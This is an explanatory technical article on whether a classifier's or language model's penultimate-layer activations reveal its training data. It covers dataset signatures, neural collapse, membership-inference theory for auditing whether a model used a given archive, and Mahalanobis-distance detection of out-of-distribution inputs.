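# Penultimate-Layer Activations as Fingerprints of a Model's Training Data

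## What the penultimate layer is and what it could reveal

The penultimate layer of a neural network is its last hidden layer. The final layer turns its output into class scores or, in a language model, into scores for the next piece of text. Training adjusts the penultimate layer to the data, so the layer's outputs may carry traces of that data. A training-data fingerprint is a measurable pattern in a trained model that differs according to its training data. A reliable fingerprint would help people when a model's developer keeps the training data secret, such as a hospital that suspects a company of using its scans. It would also help engineers who need a warning when an input lies outside the range a model can handle.

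### Layers, activations and the final linear layer

A small network might classify chest scans as normal, pneumonia or tumour. Each scan is a 64 by 64 grid of grey values, or 4,096 numbers. The first layer computes 100 numbers from these, each a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The second layer computes four numbers from those 100 in the same way. A layer's activation, or hidden representation, is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. In this network, the penultimate activation is the list of four numbers from the second layer.

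The final layer is linear. It computes the class scores as weighted sums, z = Wh + b, where h is the penultimate activation, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b is a set of three constants. Suppose a scan gives h = (2, 0, 3, 1), the constants are zero, and the rows of W are (1, 2, −1, 0) for normal, (0, −1, 2, 1) for pneumonia and (1, 0, 0, 2) for tumour. The scores are then −1 for normal, 7 for pneumonia and 4 for tumour. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives pneumonia a probability of about 95% and tumour about 5%.

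Training starts with random weights and adjusts all of them over many passes through labelled scans to reduce the error. A linear layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so the earlier layers have to position the classes where flat boundaries can separate them. Exactly where each class ends up depends on the training scans.

A language model ends with the same arrangement. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector per token. A last linear layer multiplies the top vector by a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary to get a score for each possible next token. The vector just before that multiplication corresponds to the penultimate layer, though people who work on language models usually call it the last hidden state or the "final-layer" representation. Each token has its own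 such vector, so anyone who wants a single vector for a document has to pick one token's vector or average them all.

### Datasets have signatures

Researchers looked for recognisable marks in datasets before they looked for them inside models. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) played a game called Name That Dataset, training a simple linear classifier to identify which of twelve popular image collections an image came from. They used 1,000 images from each collection. The best classifier was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

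Some of this is unsurprising, since one collection may contain more city streets and another more countryside. To control for this, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech's cars mostly appear side-on, ImageNet includes many racing cars, and small objects often block the view of the cars in LabelMe. Such differences also affected models trained on the collections. Car classifiers averaged 53.4% (in average precision, a standard accuracy measure) on images from their own collection and 27.5% on images from the others.

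Image collections have since become far larger and more varied, but telling them apart has become easier. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network to identify which of three huge web collections an image came from. It was right on 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%.

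Researchers disagree about what the network picks up. Liu and He blurred, recoloured and shrank the images, found that accuracy stayed well above chance, and concluded that low-level traces could not be the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute that conclusion in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The collections differ in their original image sizes, and resizing every image to a common format leaves faint traces of the original size. When they shrank all images to 112 pixels across before enlarging them to the usual 224, one network's accuracy fell from 84% to 71%. They also gave it 1,000 meaningless textures at a size common in one of the collections, and it assigned 808 of them to that collection. The signature is real on either account, but a good part of it may have little to do with what the pictures show.

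Liu and He's most useful result here comes from a control experiment, in which they split a single collection into three random parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. With few enough images, the network memorised every label, but its accuracy on held-out images stayed at chance. A random part of a collection has no style of its own, so a test that recognises a collection's style cannot separate the scans a developer used from scans in the same collection that the developer left out at random.

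Text collections have signatures too, and there is direct evidence that these pass into models. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a classifier to separate three collections of web text. They then generated text with three language models, each trained on one of the collections. The classifier matched the generated text to the right collection 89.15% of the time, almost the same as its 89.76% on the original documents. Because the classifier had learned only from the original documents, quirks of the models unrelated to their data are an unlikely explanation. The study tested the models' outputs and did not examine their activations.

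Activations can distinguish datasets even when the model never trained on them, so this ability is weak evidence that they reveal training data. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on activations, to find which of two datasets a conversation came from. The activations came from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model whose weights stayed fixed. Given only the user's side of the conversation, the probe was right 62.8% to 86.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Those activations represent the input text, whether or not Qwen trained on it. In a rough comparison from Liu and He's experiments, a probe on an image network that had trained on none of the three collections identified the source with 76.2% accuracy, against 78.4% for a network that had trained on all three, so most of the ability to tell the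 sources apart was present without training on them.

### Early layers are general, late layers specific

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested which layers of a network are specific to its training data by moving layers from one network to another. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and trained one eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, froze them, filled the remaining layers with random weights, and trained those on B. They considered the copied layers general if the new network did as well as the original network B, and at least partly specific to A if it did worse.

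Freezing layers can itself reduce performance, because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training and the new upper layers may not recover that fit. Yosinski and colleagues therefore built a control whose frozen layers came from network B itself, so it differed from the original B only in being cut and retrained.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, but accuracy began to fall from layer 3. The control's accuracy also fell at layers 3 to 5, so most of the loss there came from separating layers that had been trained together. At layer 6 and at layer 7, the network's penultimate layer, the control had nearly recovered but the transferred network had not, so the main cause was specificity to A. In a further experiment, the researchers put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other. Accuracy then dropped 25% by the last copied layer, compared with 8% for the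 random split.

The experiment shows that late layers depend on the training task. They aren't entirely specific to it, because late layers from a distant task still worked better than random ones. The two halves differed in their classes, so the experiment doesn't show whether late layers also depend on individual images.

Later studies found that the layers nearest the output are not always the most useful. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reported that the later layers of image networks compress their representations, and that linear probes on them do worse on unfamiliar data than probes on earlier layers. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, measured the effect in 64 networks and found it strong in 39 and negligible in 4. More classes, sharper images and more varied training images all weakened it. In language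 models, *Layer by Layer* (2025) reported that middle layers beat the last one by up to 16% on a set of 32 tasks, and that the last layer can become too specialised in predicting the next token. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, found useful information spread unevenly across the layers of many kinds of model. The penultimate layer is still a sensible place to look for traces of the training data, but it may not be the best one.

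### Four questions about a model and its data

Suppose a hospital keeps an archive of chest scans, and a company sells a model that diagnoses chest scans. People might want to know four things:

- Is this scan unlike the training data? The usual name for the task is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and a common approach measures how far the scan's activation lies from the training activations, for instance by Mahalanobis distance, which allows for their spread.
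- Did the company train on the hospital's archive, or on part of it? This is dataset auditing.
- Did the company train on this particular scan? This is membership inference. A scan from the training set is a member, and any other scan is a non-member.
- What kind of data did the company train on? Here the investigator has no candidate scan or archive to check and tries to describe the training data from the model alone.

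The answers can differ, as four situations show.

| Situation | Is the scan unlike the training data? | Did the company use the archive? | Did it use this scan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trained on the archive. The scan dates from last week, from the same machine. | No | Yes | No |
| The company trained only on a second hospital's scans, from the same make of machine. The scan is in the archive. | No | No | No |
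| The company trained on the archive, including this scan, which shows a very rare malformation. | Quite possibly | Yes | Yes |
| The patient attended both hospitals, and the second one supplied the scan. | No | No | Yes |

In all four situations, the model was trained on chest scans from one make of machine. An investigator who described the training data that way would be right each time but would not learn whether the company had used the archive.

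Overlap between hospitals is a practical problem. Liu and Tsaftaris (2020), in *Have you forgotten?*, consider a group of data providers who build a diagnostic model together. One provider leaves and wants proof that the model no longer depends on its data. They point out that a membership test can raise false alarms when sources overlap, for example when two vendors work with the same hospital or one patient visits several hospitals. Similar sources can cause the same problem even if they share no scans. But scans do carry marks of their origin. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work that identified the source dataset of brain MRI scans with 71.5% accuracy.

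The questions also differ in difficulty. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, looked at how confident image networks were on groups of images. Ten to twenty images were enough to tell the ImageNet training set from an unrelated photo collection, but it took about 500 to tell it from ImageNet's validation set, which has the same origin and labelling. The first comparison could have succeeded because the two collections differ in content. Only the second comes close to isolating use in training, and confusing the two questions leads people to mistake an unfamiliar input for a non-member.

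### Access to the model

An investigator's measurements depend on their access to the model. White-box access includes the weights, so the investigator can read activations at any layer, while black-box access provides only the outputs. Liu and Tsaftaris assume intermediate access, in which the auditor sees the model's scores and knows its general design but doesn't have the weights. In the network they built to recognise handwritten digits, the penultimate activation has 1,024 numbers and the output has ten. A hospital that buys the diagnostic model would normally have only the outputs, while a regulator or a court might be able to demand the weights.

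### Measuring how well a test works

Most tests give each input a score, and the tester picks a threshold and labels inputs above it "member" (or "unfamiliar", depending on the question). The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real members that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of non-members that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

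AUC summarises a test's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) describes performance at a single threshold. *DIME* (2026) defines TPR at 1% FPR as the highest TPR achievable with an FPR of at most 1%, and recommends it when someone has to defend a claim about an individual example.

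AUC and TPR at 1% FPR can disagree badly. In an example with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, test X scores 50 of the non-members above every member and the other 950 below every member. A random member scores higher than a random non-member 95% of the time, so the AUC is 0.95. But a 1% FPR allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold must sit among the 50 top-scoring non-members, above every member, and the test identifies no members. Test Y scores 200 members above everything else and mixes the remaining 800 at random with the non-members. Its AUC is only 0.60 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5), yet at 1% FPR it identifies the 200 and about eight more, a TPR of roughly 21%. A hospital that wants to accuse a company of training on a particular scan needs test Y, because it can identify some members with few false alarms.

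Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, made this argument about membership inference in general. They asked for results at false-positive rates of 0.1% or lower and found that most earlier methods did poorly there. *ImpMIA* (2025) gives a real example of two tests with the same AUC, about 0.81, on a standard set of small images. One fails at low false-positive rates because it mostly exploited the model's low confidence on the non-members.

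Even a low false-positive rate can mislead when members are rare, as *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) warns. If the hospital checks 100,000 scans, of which the company used 1,000, a test with a TPR of 20% at 1% FPR will correctly flag 200 scans and wrongly flag 990, so about five in six flags are false. At 0.1% FPR with the same TPR, it would wrongly flag only 99, and two thirds of the flags would be right. An auditor who asks only whether the company used the archive at all has an easier task, because weak evidence from thousands of scans can add up, provided that the comparison scans differ from the archive only in whether they were used in training.

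## Theory: why training shapes the last layers, and what activations can add to outputs

Training keeps changing a classifier's penultimate layer long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training data. This happens because training usually reduces the cross-entropy loss, which can keep falling even when every answer is correct. For a single example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. In the chest-scan network, a pneumonia scan with scores of −1, 7 and 4 had a probability of about 95% for the correct class, so its loss is about 0.05. The diagnosis is already right, but a wider gap between the pneumonia score and the other two would reduce the loss further.

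Training can widen the gap in two ways, by changing the earlier layers, which determine the activation h, and by changing the final weights W. The loss falls fastest when h moves towards the correct class's row of W and away from the average of all the rows, weighted by the classes' current probabilities. For this scan, that direction is almost exactly the pneumonia row minus the tumour row, since tumour is the only other class with much probability. Training also adds a small multiple of h to the pneumonia row and subtracts smaller multiples from the other two. Each class's activations and its row of weights therefore tend to move towards each other.

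### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured where this process leads. They trained three standard designs of image network on seven datasets, with equal numbers of images in each class, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. Well before the end, the networks classified almost every training image correctly, and further training only pushed the loss closer to zero. During this late phase the penultimate layer settled into a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four parts:

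1. The activations of each class gather round their mean, until the spread within a class is negligible compared with the distances between classes.
2. The class means spread out evenly. Measured from the overall mean, they all have the same length, and every pair forms the same angle, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes. No wider equal spacing is possible. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
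3. Each class's row of W lines up with its class mean, apart from a common scale.
4. The network in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

Papyan and colleagues also proved that the first two parts imply the others if the final layer either minimizes squared error or maximizes the margin between classes, given its activations. In a fully collapsed chest-scan network, every pneumonia scan in the training set would produce the same four numbers.

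Real networks may stop well short of full collapse. The experiments used balanced classes and left out the randomly altered copies of images that engineers often add. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) note that training rarely reaches full collapse in practice, and that C evenly spread means need at least C − 1 dimensions. The penultimate activation of ViT-B, a common image model, has 768 dimensions, too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Language models face the same obstacle, because their vocabularies usually contain far more tokens than their hidden vectors have dimensions.

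### Training examples, unseen examples and unrelated inputs

The first part of neural collapse concerns training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, checked whether it extends to unseen images of the same classes. They divided the average squared distance between an activation and its class mean by the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. As training went on, this ratio approached zero for training images in many of their settings, but it never became negligible for test images. Unseen images mostly land nearest to the right mean, or the network would misclassify them, but they stay scattered around it.

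A member therefore tends to lie closer to its class mean than a non-member of the same class, and a membership test can measure this difference. The size of the difference depends on how closely the network has fitted its training data. When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 images to 50,000, the training images clustered less tightly and the test images more tightly. They also point out that developers often train on web text for less than one pass through the data, and that a model trained this way would not show this collapse.

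Collapse also removes information. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained only to separate animals from objects, using images of five kinds of animal and five kinds of object. If every image mapped to one of two points, no later classifier could use those activations to identify the kind correctly more than 20% of the time. Similarly, a scan's activation could lie so close to the class mean that it revealed the scan was in the training data, yet contain no information about the hospital or machine that produced it. In a small preliminary experiment, Hui and colleagues found that earlier layers collapsed later and less completely, so those layers may keep more of the detail.

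Training does not directly constrain the activations of unrelated inputs, such as a photograph of a dog given to the chest-scan network. *NECO* (2023) reported that the average activation of such inputs tends to become perpendicular to the class means as training proceeds. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that, as a result, the activations of unrelated inputs shrink towards zero if only the directions in which the training activations mainly vary are kept. Kim and Yoon describe a different pattern, in which a familiar input lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an unrelated input is far from all of them and not clearly closer to any one. Detection methods compute scores from these patterns.

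A scan that lies far from the nearest class mean may therefore still have been in the training data. In a partly collapsed network, a training scan with a rare malformation may lie farther from its nearest class mean than an ordinary scan that the company never used.

### From softmax scores to Gaussian classes

Many detection methods treat the activations of each class as a Gaussian cloud, a bell curve in many dimensions. This picture has an exact link to the softmax classifier. Suppose the activations of class c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, a table that records how widely each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose also that Σ is the same for every class and that a share π_c of all examples belongs to class c. The density of h within class c is then proportional to

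exp(−½ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)).

The product (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from h to the class mean. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given h is proportional to π_c times this density. The logarithm of that quantity, multiplied out, is

log π_c − ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The term ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. What remains is a linear score, w_c·h + b_c, with

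w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = log π_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore give exactly a softmax classifier. *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) uses a simpler version in which features vary independently within a class, so each weight is a mean divided by a variance.

For example, suppose h is a single number and two equally common classes have means 0 and 2, each with variance 1. The weights are 0 and 2, and the constants are 0 and −2 (leaving out log π_c, which is the same for both). At h = 1, both scores are 0. At h = 2, the scores are 0 and 2, and the second class has a probability of 88%.

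The argument does not work in reverse. Classes with means −1 and 3 and variance 2 give exactly the same probabilities at every value of h, so the final weights alone do not determine the means. A softmax classifier also does not imply that its classes are Gaussian, since other distributions can produce the same probabilities. The assumptions can fail too. If the classes have different covariances, the quadratic term no longer cancels, and if a layer sets negative results to zero, as in the chest-scan network, its activations cannot be exactly Gaussian.

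The term that cancels is important for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose h has a second number, independent of the first, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. An input with a value of 10 for this number would be very improbable in either class, but the model would output the same class probabilities as for a value of 0. We could therefore detect that the input was unusual from the activation but not from the output.

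In *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks*, Seo, Lee and Kwak (2021) derived a different link, which uses only the directions of the vectors. A class's score, leaving out the constant, is the length of its row of weights times the length of the activation times the cosine of the angle between them. If the rows all have the same length, the activations all have the same length, and the classes are balanced, the softmax formula matches Bayes' rule for von Mises–Fisher distributions. These are roughly equivalent to Gaussians on the surface of a sphere, and their density falls as the angle from a central direction grows. Each class's central direction is the direction of its row of W, and the product of the row and activation lengths determines how tightly the activations cluster around it.

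On this account, cross-entropy training ties the distribution of each class's activations to the final layer's weights, so someone with the weights can estimate the distribution without any data. Seo and colleagues tried this with a trained network. They drew artificial activations based on its final weights, then used its average predictions on them to help train a smaller network. The smaller network's accuracy on a 100-class dataset rose from 73.3% to 74.3%. They had to set by hand how tightly the activations clustered, because the weights do not determine the activations' lengths.

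The assumption of equal lengths holds only roughly. When Seo and colleagues set all lengths to one in nine ImageNet networks, accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 2.7 percentage points. The networks therefore choose a class mostly from directions, but lengths might still be useful for a membership test. Like the Gaussian link, the link to von Mises–Fisher distributions is not reversible. The main direct evidence for it comes from a small digit classifier, whose activations came to match the predicted distributions as training progressed. Because the link concerns whole classes, it cannot be used to recognise an individual training example.

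### Can activations reveal membership when outputs cannot?

The penultimate activation and the final weights together determine the outputs, so anyone who has both can run every test that needs only outputs. The best test on activations must therefore be at least as good as the best test on outputs. Different activations can also produce the same outputs. In the chest-scan network, the activations (2, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 3, 2) both give scores of −1, 7 and 4. This example does not show whether such differences are related to membership.

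Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived conditions under which a model's activations reveal no more about its training data than its outputs do. Training is random, so the same data can produce different weights θ. The main assumption is that the probability of θ is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where L(θ) is the total loss on the training examples and the temperature T sets how random training is. Sablayrolles and colleagues also assume that each candidate example entered the training set independently, with a fixed probability.

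Now hold the rest of the training set fixed and add one scan, z. The total loss grows by ℓ(θ, z), the model's loss on that scan. The probability of each θ is therefore multiplied by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), and then by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one again. If we write the constant as exp(τ(z)/T), the weights θ are

exp((τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z))/T)

times as probable with z in the training set as without it. Two models with the same loss on z have the same ratio, however much their weights and activations differ. Under these assumptions, nothing inside the model adds to what the loss reveals. If the tester does not know the rest of the training set, the optimal test averages over the possibilities.

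The threshold τ(z) is roughly the loss that z typically has in models that never trained on it. Suppose a scan has a 50% prior probability of being in the training data, a threshold of 0.5 and an actual loss of 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probability of membership rises to 61%. At a temperature of 0.1, it rises to 99%, because the same gap between threshold and loss is stronger evidence when training is less random.

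Even under the theorem, a low loss alone does not prove membership, because an easy scan has a low loss in any competent model. The tester has to know what loss to expect for that particular scan. Sablayrolles and colleagues could not compute the threshold exactly and used approximations, the simplest of which is a single threshold for every example. Even where the theorem holds, activations might help in practice by showing how hard a scan is. Still, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* cites the theorem as one reason to study only black-box tests.

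Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption that the probability of θ follows exp(−L(θ)/T). Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which chooses each change to the weights using a small random batch of examples. The formula suits a special version of this method, with steps that shrink towards zero and carefully chosen added noise. In ordinary training the steps stay fairly large, and the noise comes from the choice of batches. Suri and colleagues used earlier results on such training near a minimum of the loss, and found that the probability of θ also depends on the gradient, which describes how the loss changes as each weight changes, and the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves.

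Their test therefore adds two main quantities to the loss. The first, the size of H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ, z), estimates how far the weights would shift if z counted for more in training. Here H is the Hessian and ∇ℓ(θ, z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The second measures how well the direction of that shift agrees with the combined effect of the other training examples. Two further terms, from a penalty on large weights, made almost no difference. The test beat a leading black-box test on two of three small tasks.

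The reply undermines the general claim that outputs are enough, but it doesn't show how much information they leave out. The tester has to know every other record in the training set, and the Hessian is practical to compute only for small networks. The derivation also assumes that removing one record leaves the minimum loss and the curvature unchanged, and that the minimum loss is not zero. The last assumption fits poorly with networks that approach zero loss during neural collapse. Suri and colleagues say that it is still unknown how well black-box tests could perform at best.

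Their test uses gradients rather than activations directly, but the two are related. For row j of the final layer, the gradient of the loss is (p_j − y_j)h, where p_j is the predicted probability of class j, y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and h is the penultimate activation. Anyone who has h, the outputs and the correct label can therefore compute this gradient. If the two activations above came from two pneumonia scans, the outputs would be identical but the gradients would point in different directions.

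*ImpMIA* relies on a theory that better suits the case of near-zero loss. For certain simple networks that classify every training example correctly, further training moves the weights towards a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example. Each gradient describes how the weights affect the example's margin, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. In the final layer, ignoring constants, the pneumonia row becomes a weighted sum of the activations of pneumonia scans in the training set, minus a similar sum over scans of other classes for which pneumonia was the highest-scoring wrong class. The *ImpMIA* test takes a pool of candidates, finds the weighted sum of their gradients that best reproduces the trained weights, and treats a large coefficient as a sign of membership. In theory, only the examples with the smallest margins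 have nonzero coefficients, so the test could miss members that the network classifies easily.

### Why hidden features do not line up between networks

A tester who knows some members and non-members can compare their activations in the target model directly. Without such examples, testers usually train several shadow models on their own data, record how members and non-members differ in those models, and look for the same difference in the target. This works for outputs because each position stands for the same class in every model (the second is always pneumonia, for example), but the units in a hidden layer have no such fixed order.

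Suppose we swap the first and third neurons of the chest-scan network's penultimate layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them. The activation (2, 0, 3, 1) becomes (3, 0, 2, 1), but the scores stay the same for every scan. Four neurons can be ordered in 24 ways, and for 500 neurons the number of orderings has more than 1,100 digits. We can also rescale a neuron without changing the scores. If we double the weights and constant that feed it and halve the weights that leave it, only its activation doubles.

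Training does not favor any particular order of features across a layer's neurons. Leino and Fredrikson note that features can end up in different neurons even when two networks share the same design, data and settings, if the randomness in training differs. A classifier trained on shadow models might therefore learn that members have a high value in neuron 2, when the matching feature in the target model is in neuron 317.

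*Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem mainly to the random weights at the start of training. Cretu and colleagues trained pairs of small image networks that differed in one respect at a time and measured the distance between their weights. In the first layer, different starting weights gave a distance of 12.1, about the same as shuffling the target's filters at random (11.8). With the same starting weights, the distance was 3.4 for a different order of training images and 5.1 for an entirely separate set of images. This should help an auditor of a fine-tuned model if the base model's weights are public, because shadow models can then start from those weights.

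The misalignment between the models' neurons hid a real signal. A classifier trained on the target's own penultimate activations separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.81, but one trained on those of ten shadow models had an AUC of only 0.51. When Cretu and colleagues reordered each shadow model's neurons to match the most similar neurons in the target, the AUC returned to 0.81. Perfect matching is not always possible, since a shadow model may contain neurons with no counterpart in the target.

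Leino and Fredrikson avoid the matching problem by keeping the target's earlier layers. The tester collects fresh scans from the same source as the training data, passes them through those layers, and trains a new final layer on the resulting activations. Both final layers receive the same features in the same order, so differences between their weights can show how the training scans differed from the fresh ones.

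The Gaussian formula shows why this difference is useful. Suppose that, for one class, feature j has mean m_j among the training scans and μ_j among scans in general, with the same variance σ_j² in both groups. Assume also that features vary independently. The best membership test then gives feature j a weight of (m_j − μ_j)/σ_j². By the earlier formula, m_j/σ_j² is a weight in the target's final layer, and μ_j/σ_j² is approximately the matching weight in the new one. Subtracting the new layer's row for that class from the target's therefore gives approximately the weights for the test.

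In one of Leino and Fredrikson's examples, a face-recognition network's training data included a photograph of Tony Blair with a distinctive pink background. The network relied on the background to recognise him in that photograph, but on his face in new ones. A tester who saw only the predicted name and the confidence score could miss the difference.

The method assumes that activations vary equally among training scans and new ones, but neural collapse makes the training activations vary less. Chance differences between the means also shrink as the training set grows. With 10,000 independent scans in a class, the typical difference is only 1% of a feature's standard deviation, so the test has to combine weak evidence from many features. Cretu and colleagues found that the version using only the last layer did worse than an ordinary shadow-model test with the same features.

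## Benchmark tests: detecting unfamiliar inputs

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is easier than testing membership. A membership test must distinguish training scans from unused scans of the same kind, whose activations may differ only slightly, whereas a photograph of a dog differs far more from a chest scan. Detection requires a measure of how far an input's activation lies from those of the training data, and comparing such measures requires a benchmark.

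### The standard design

Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, then mix that dataset's test images with images from a different dataset. A detector scores every image, and the researchers measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The first dataset is often CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and dogs. The unfamiliar images might come from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

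These studies count familiar images as the positive cases. They usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar test images, and report the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. This is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95, and lower is better. With 10,000 images in each group, an FPR95 of 30% means that the detector wrongly flags 500 familiar images and accepts 3,000 unfamiliar ones.

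The simplest detector treats a low top softmax probability as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. But networks often give high probabilities to images unlike anything in their training data, so researchers began looking at the activations instead.

### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the method on which much later work builds. It needs a trained classifier and its labelled training images, but no retraining:

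1. Pass every training image through the network and record its penultimate activation h.
2. Average the activations of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each activation the mean of its class, and use all these differences together to compute a single covariance Σ for every class.
4. For a new image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from its activation to each class mean, and keep the smallest.
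5. Flag the image as unfamiliar if that smallest distance exceeds a threshold.

The choice of a shared covariance comes from the link between Gaussian classes and the softmax classifier.

A small example shows why this distance can succeed where softmax confidence fails. Suppose the penultimate layer produces two numbers, and two equally common classes have means (0, 0) and (4, 0). In both classes, the numbers vary independently, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie 2 units from the nearest mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each number's squared difference from the mean by its variance and adds the results, which gives 2²/1 = 4 for the first point and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second.

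The matching softmax classifier gives the first class a score of 0 everywhere and the second class a score of 4x − 8, where x is the activation's first number. At (2, 0) both scores are 0, so each class gets a probability of 50%. At (0, 2) the scores are 0 and −8, so the first class gets a probability of over 99.9%. If the classes really are Gaussian, activations near (2, 0) are about 800 times as common as activations near (0, 2), so the classifier makes its more confident prediction at the much rarer point.

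Lee and colleagues refined the method by changing each image's pixels very slightly in the direction that reduced its distance to the nearest class, which widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. They also computed distances at several layers and combined them using weights from a logistic regression.

The refinements account for much of the method's success. For a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, softmax confidence detected 32% of the unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold. The penultimate-layer distance alone detected 55%, and the full method detected 96%. ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts the input and rescales the softmax, detected 87%, so the distance outperformed it only with the refinements.

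Lee and colleagues tuned these settings on 1,000 images from each of the two datasets, including the unfamiliar one. They also tried tuning without unfamiliar images, using altered familiar images instead. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, this reduced the share of unfamiliar scene photographs detected from 90.9% to 56.6%. Engineers rarely know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will arrive, so the lower figure is closer to what they could expect.

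### Why the distance works

In the two-number example, the number that reveals the strange point is useless for classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found much the same in a real network. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 activations in its penultimate layer, and ranked the directions in that activation space by how much the training activations varied along them. A linear classifier using only the top nine directions was right 94.1% of the time, the same as one using all 512. One using only the other 503 was right 20.5% of the time.

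The ranking reversed for detecting SVHN images. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.881 in the top nine directions, 0.941 in the other 503 and 0.939 in all 512. Training activations barely vary along the low-ranked directions, so even a modest deviation there produces a large distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi then dropped the class labels and measured the distance to a single overall mean, with no loss in AUC.

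The Gaussian derivation therefore motivated the method but does not fully explain its success, since much of the signal comes from directions that the classifier hardly uses. This also suggests that softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance rely on different information. Kamoi and Kobayashi got better results by combining the distance with ODIN. On one CIFAR-100 test with unfamiliar images not used for tuning, the AUC was 0.68 for ODIN, 0.72 for the original distance and 0.86 for the combination.

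### Directions the classifier ignores

Changing an activation in some directions has no effect on the class scores. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out that a layer with fewer outputs than inputs always has such directions, which together form its null space. In the chest-scan network, adding any multiple of (2, −1, 0, −1) to an activation leaves all three scores unchanged. The paper showed that noise confined to a network's null space can alter an image without changing the network's output, and it proposed flagging inputs with a large component in that space.

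In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) used a broader set of directions. They kept the D directions that account for most of the training activations and called the part of a new activation outside those directions its residual. A long residual means that the activation points in a direction that was rare among the training activations. *In or Out?* (2023), a comparison of detectors, set D at 1,000 for activations of at least 2,048 numbers and at 512 for most smaller ones.

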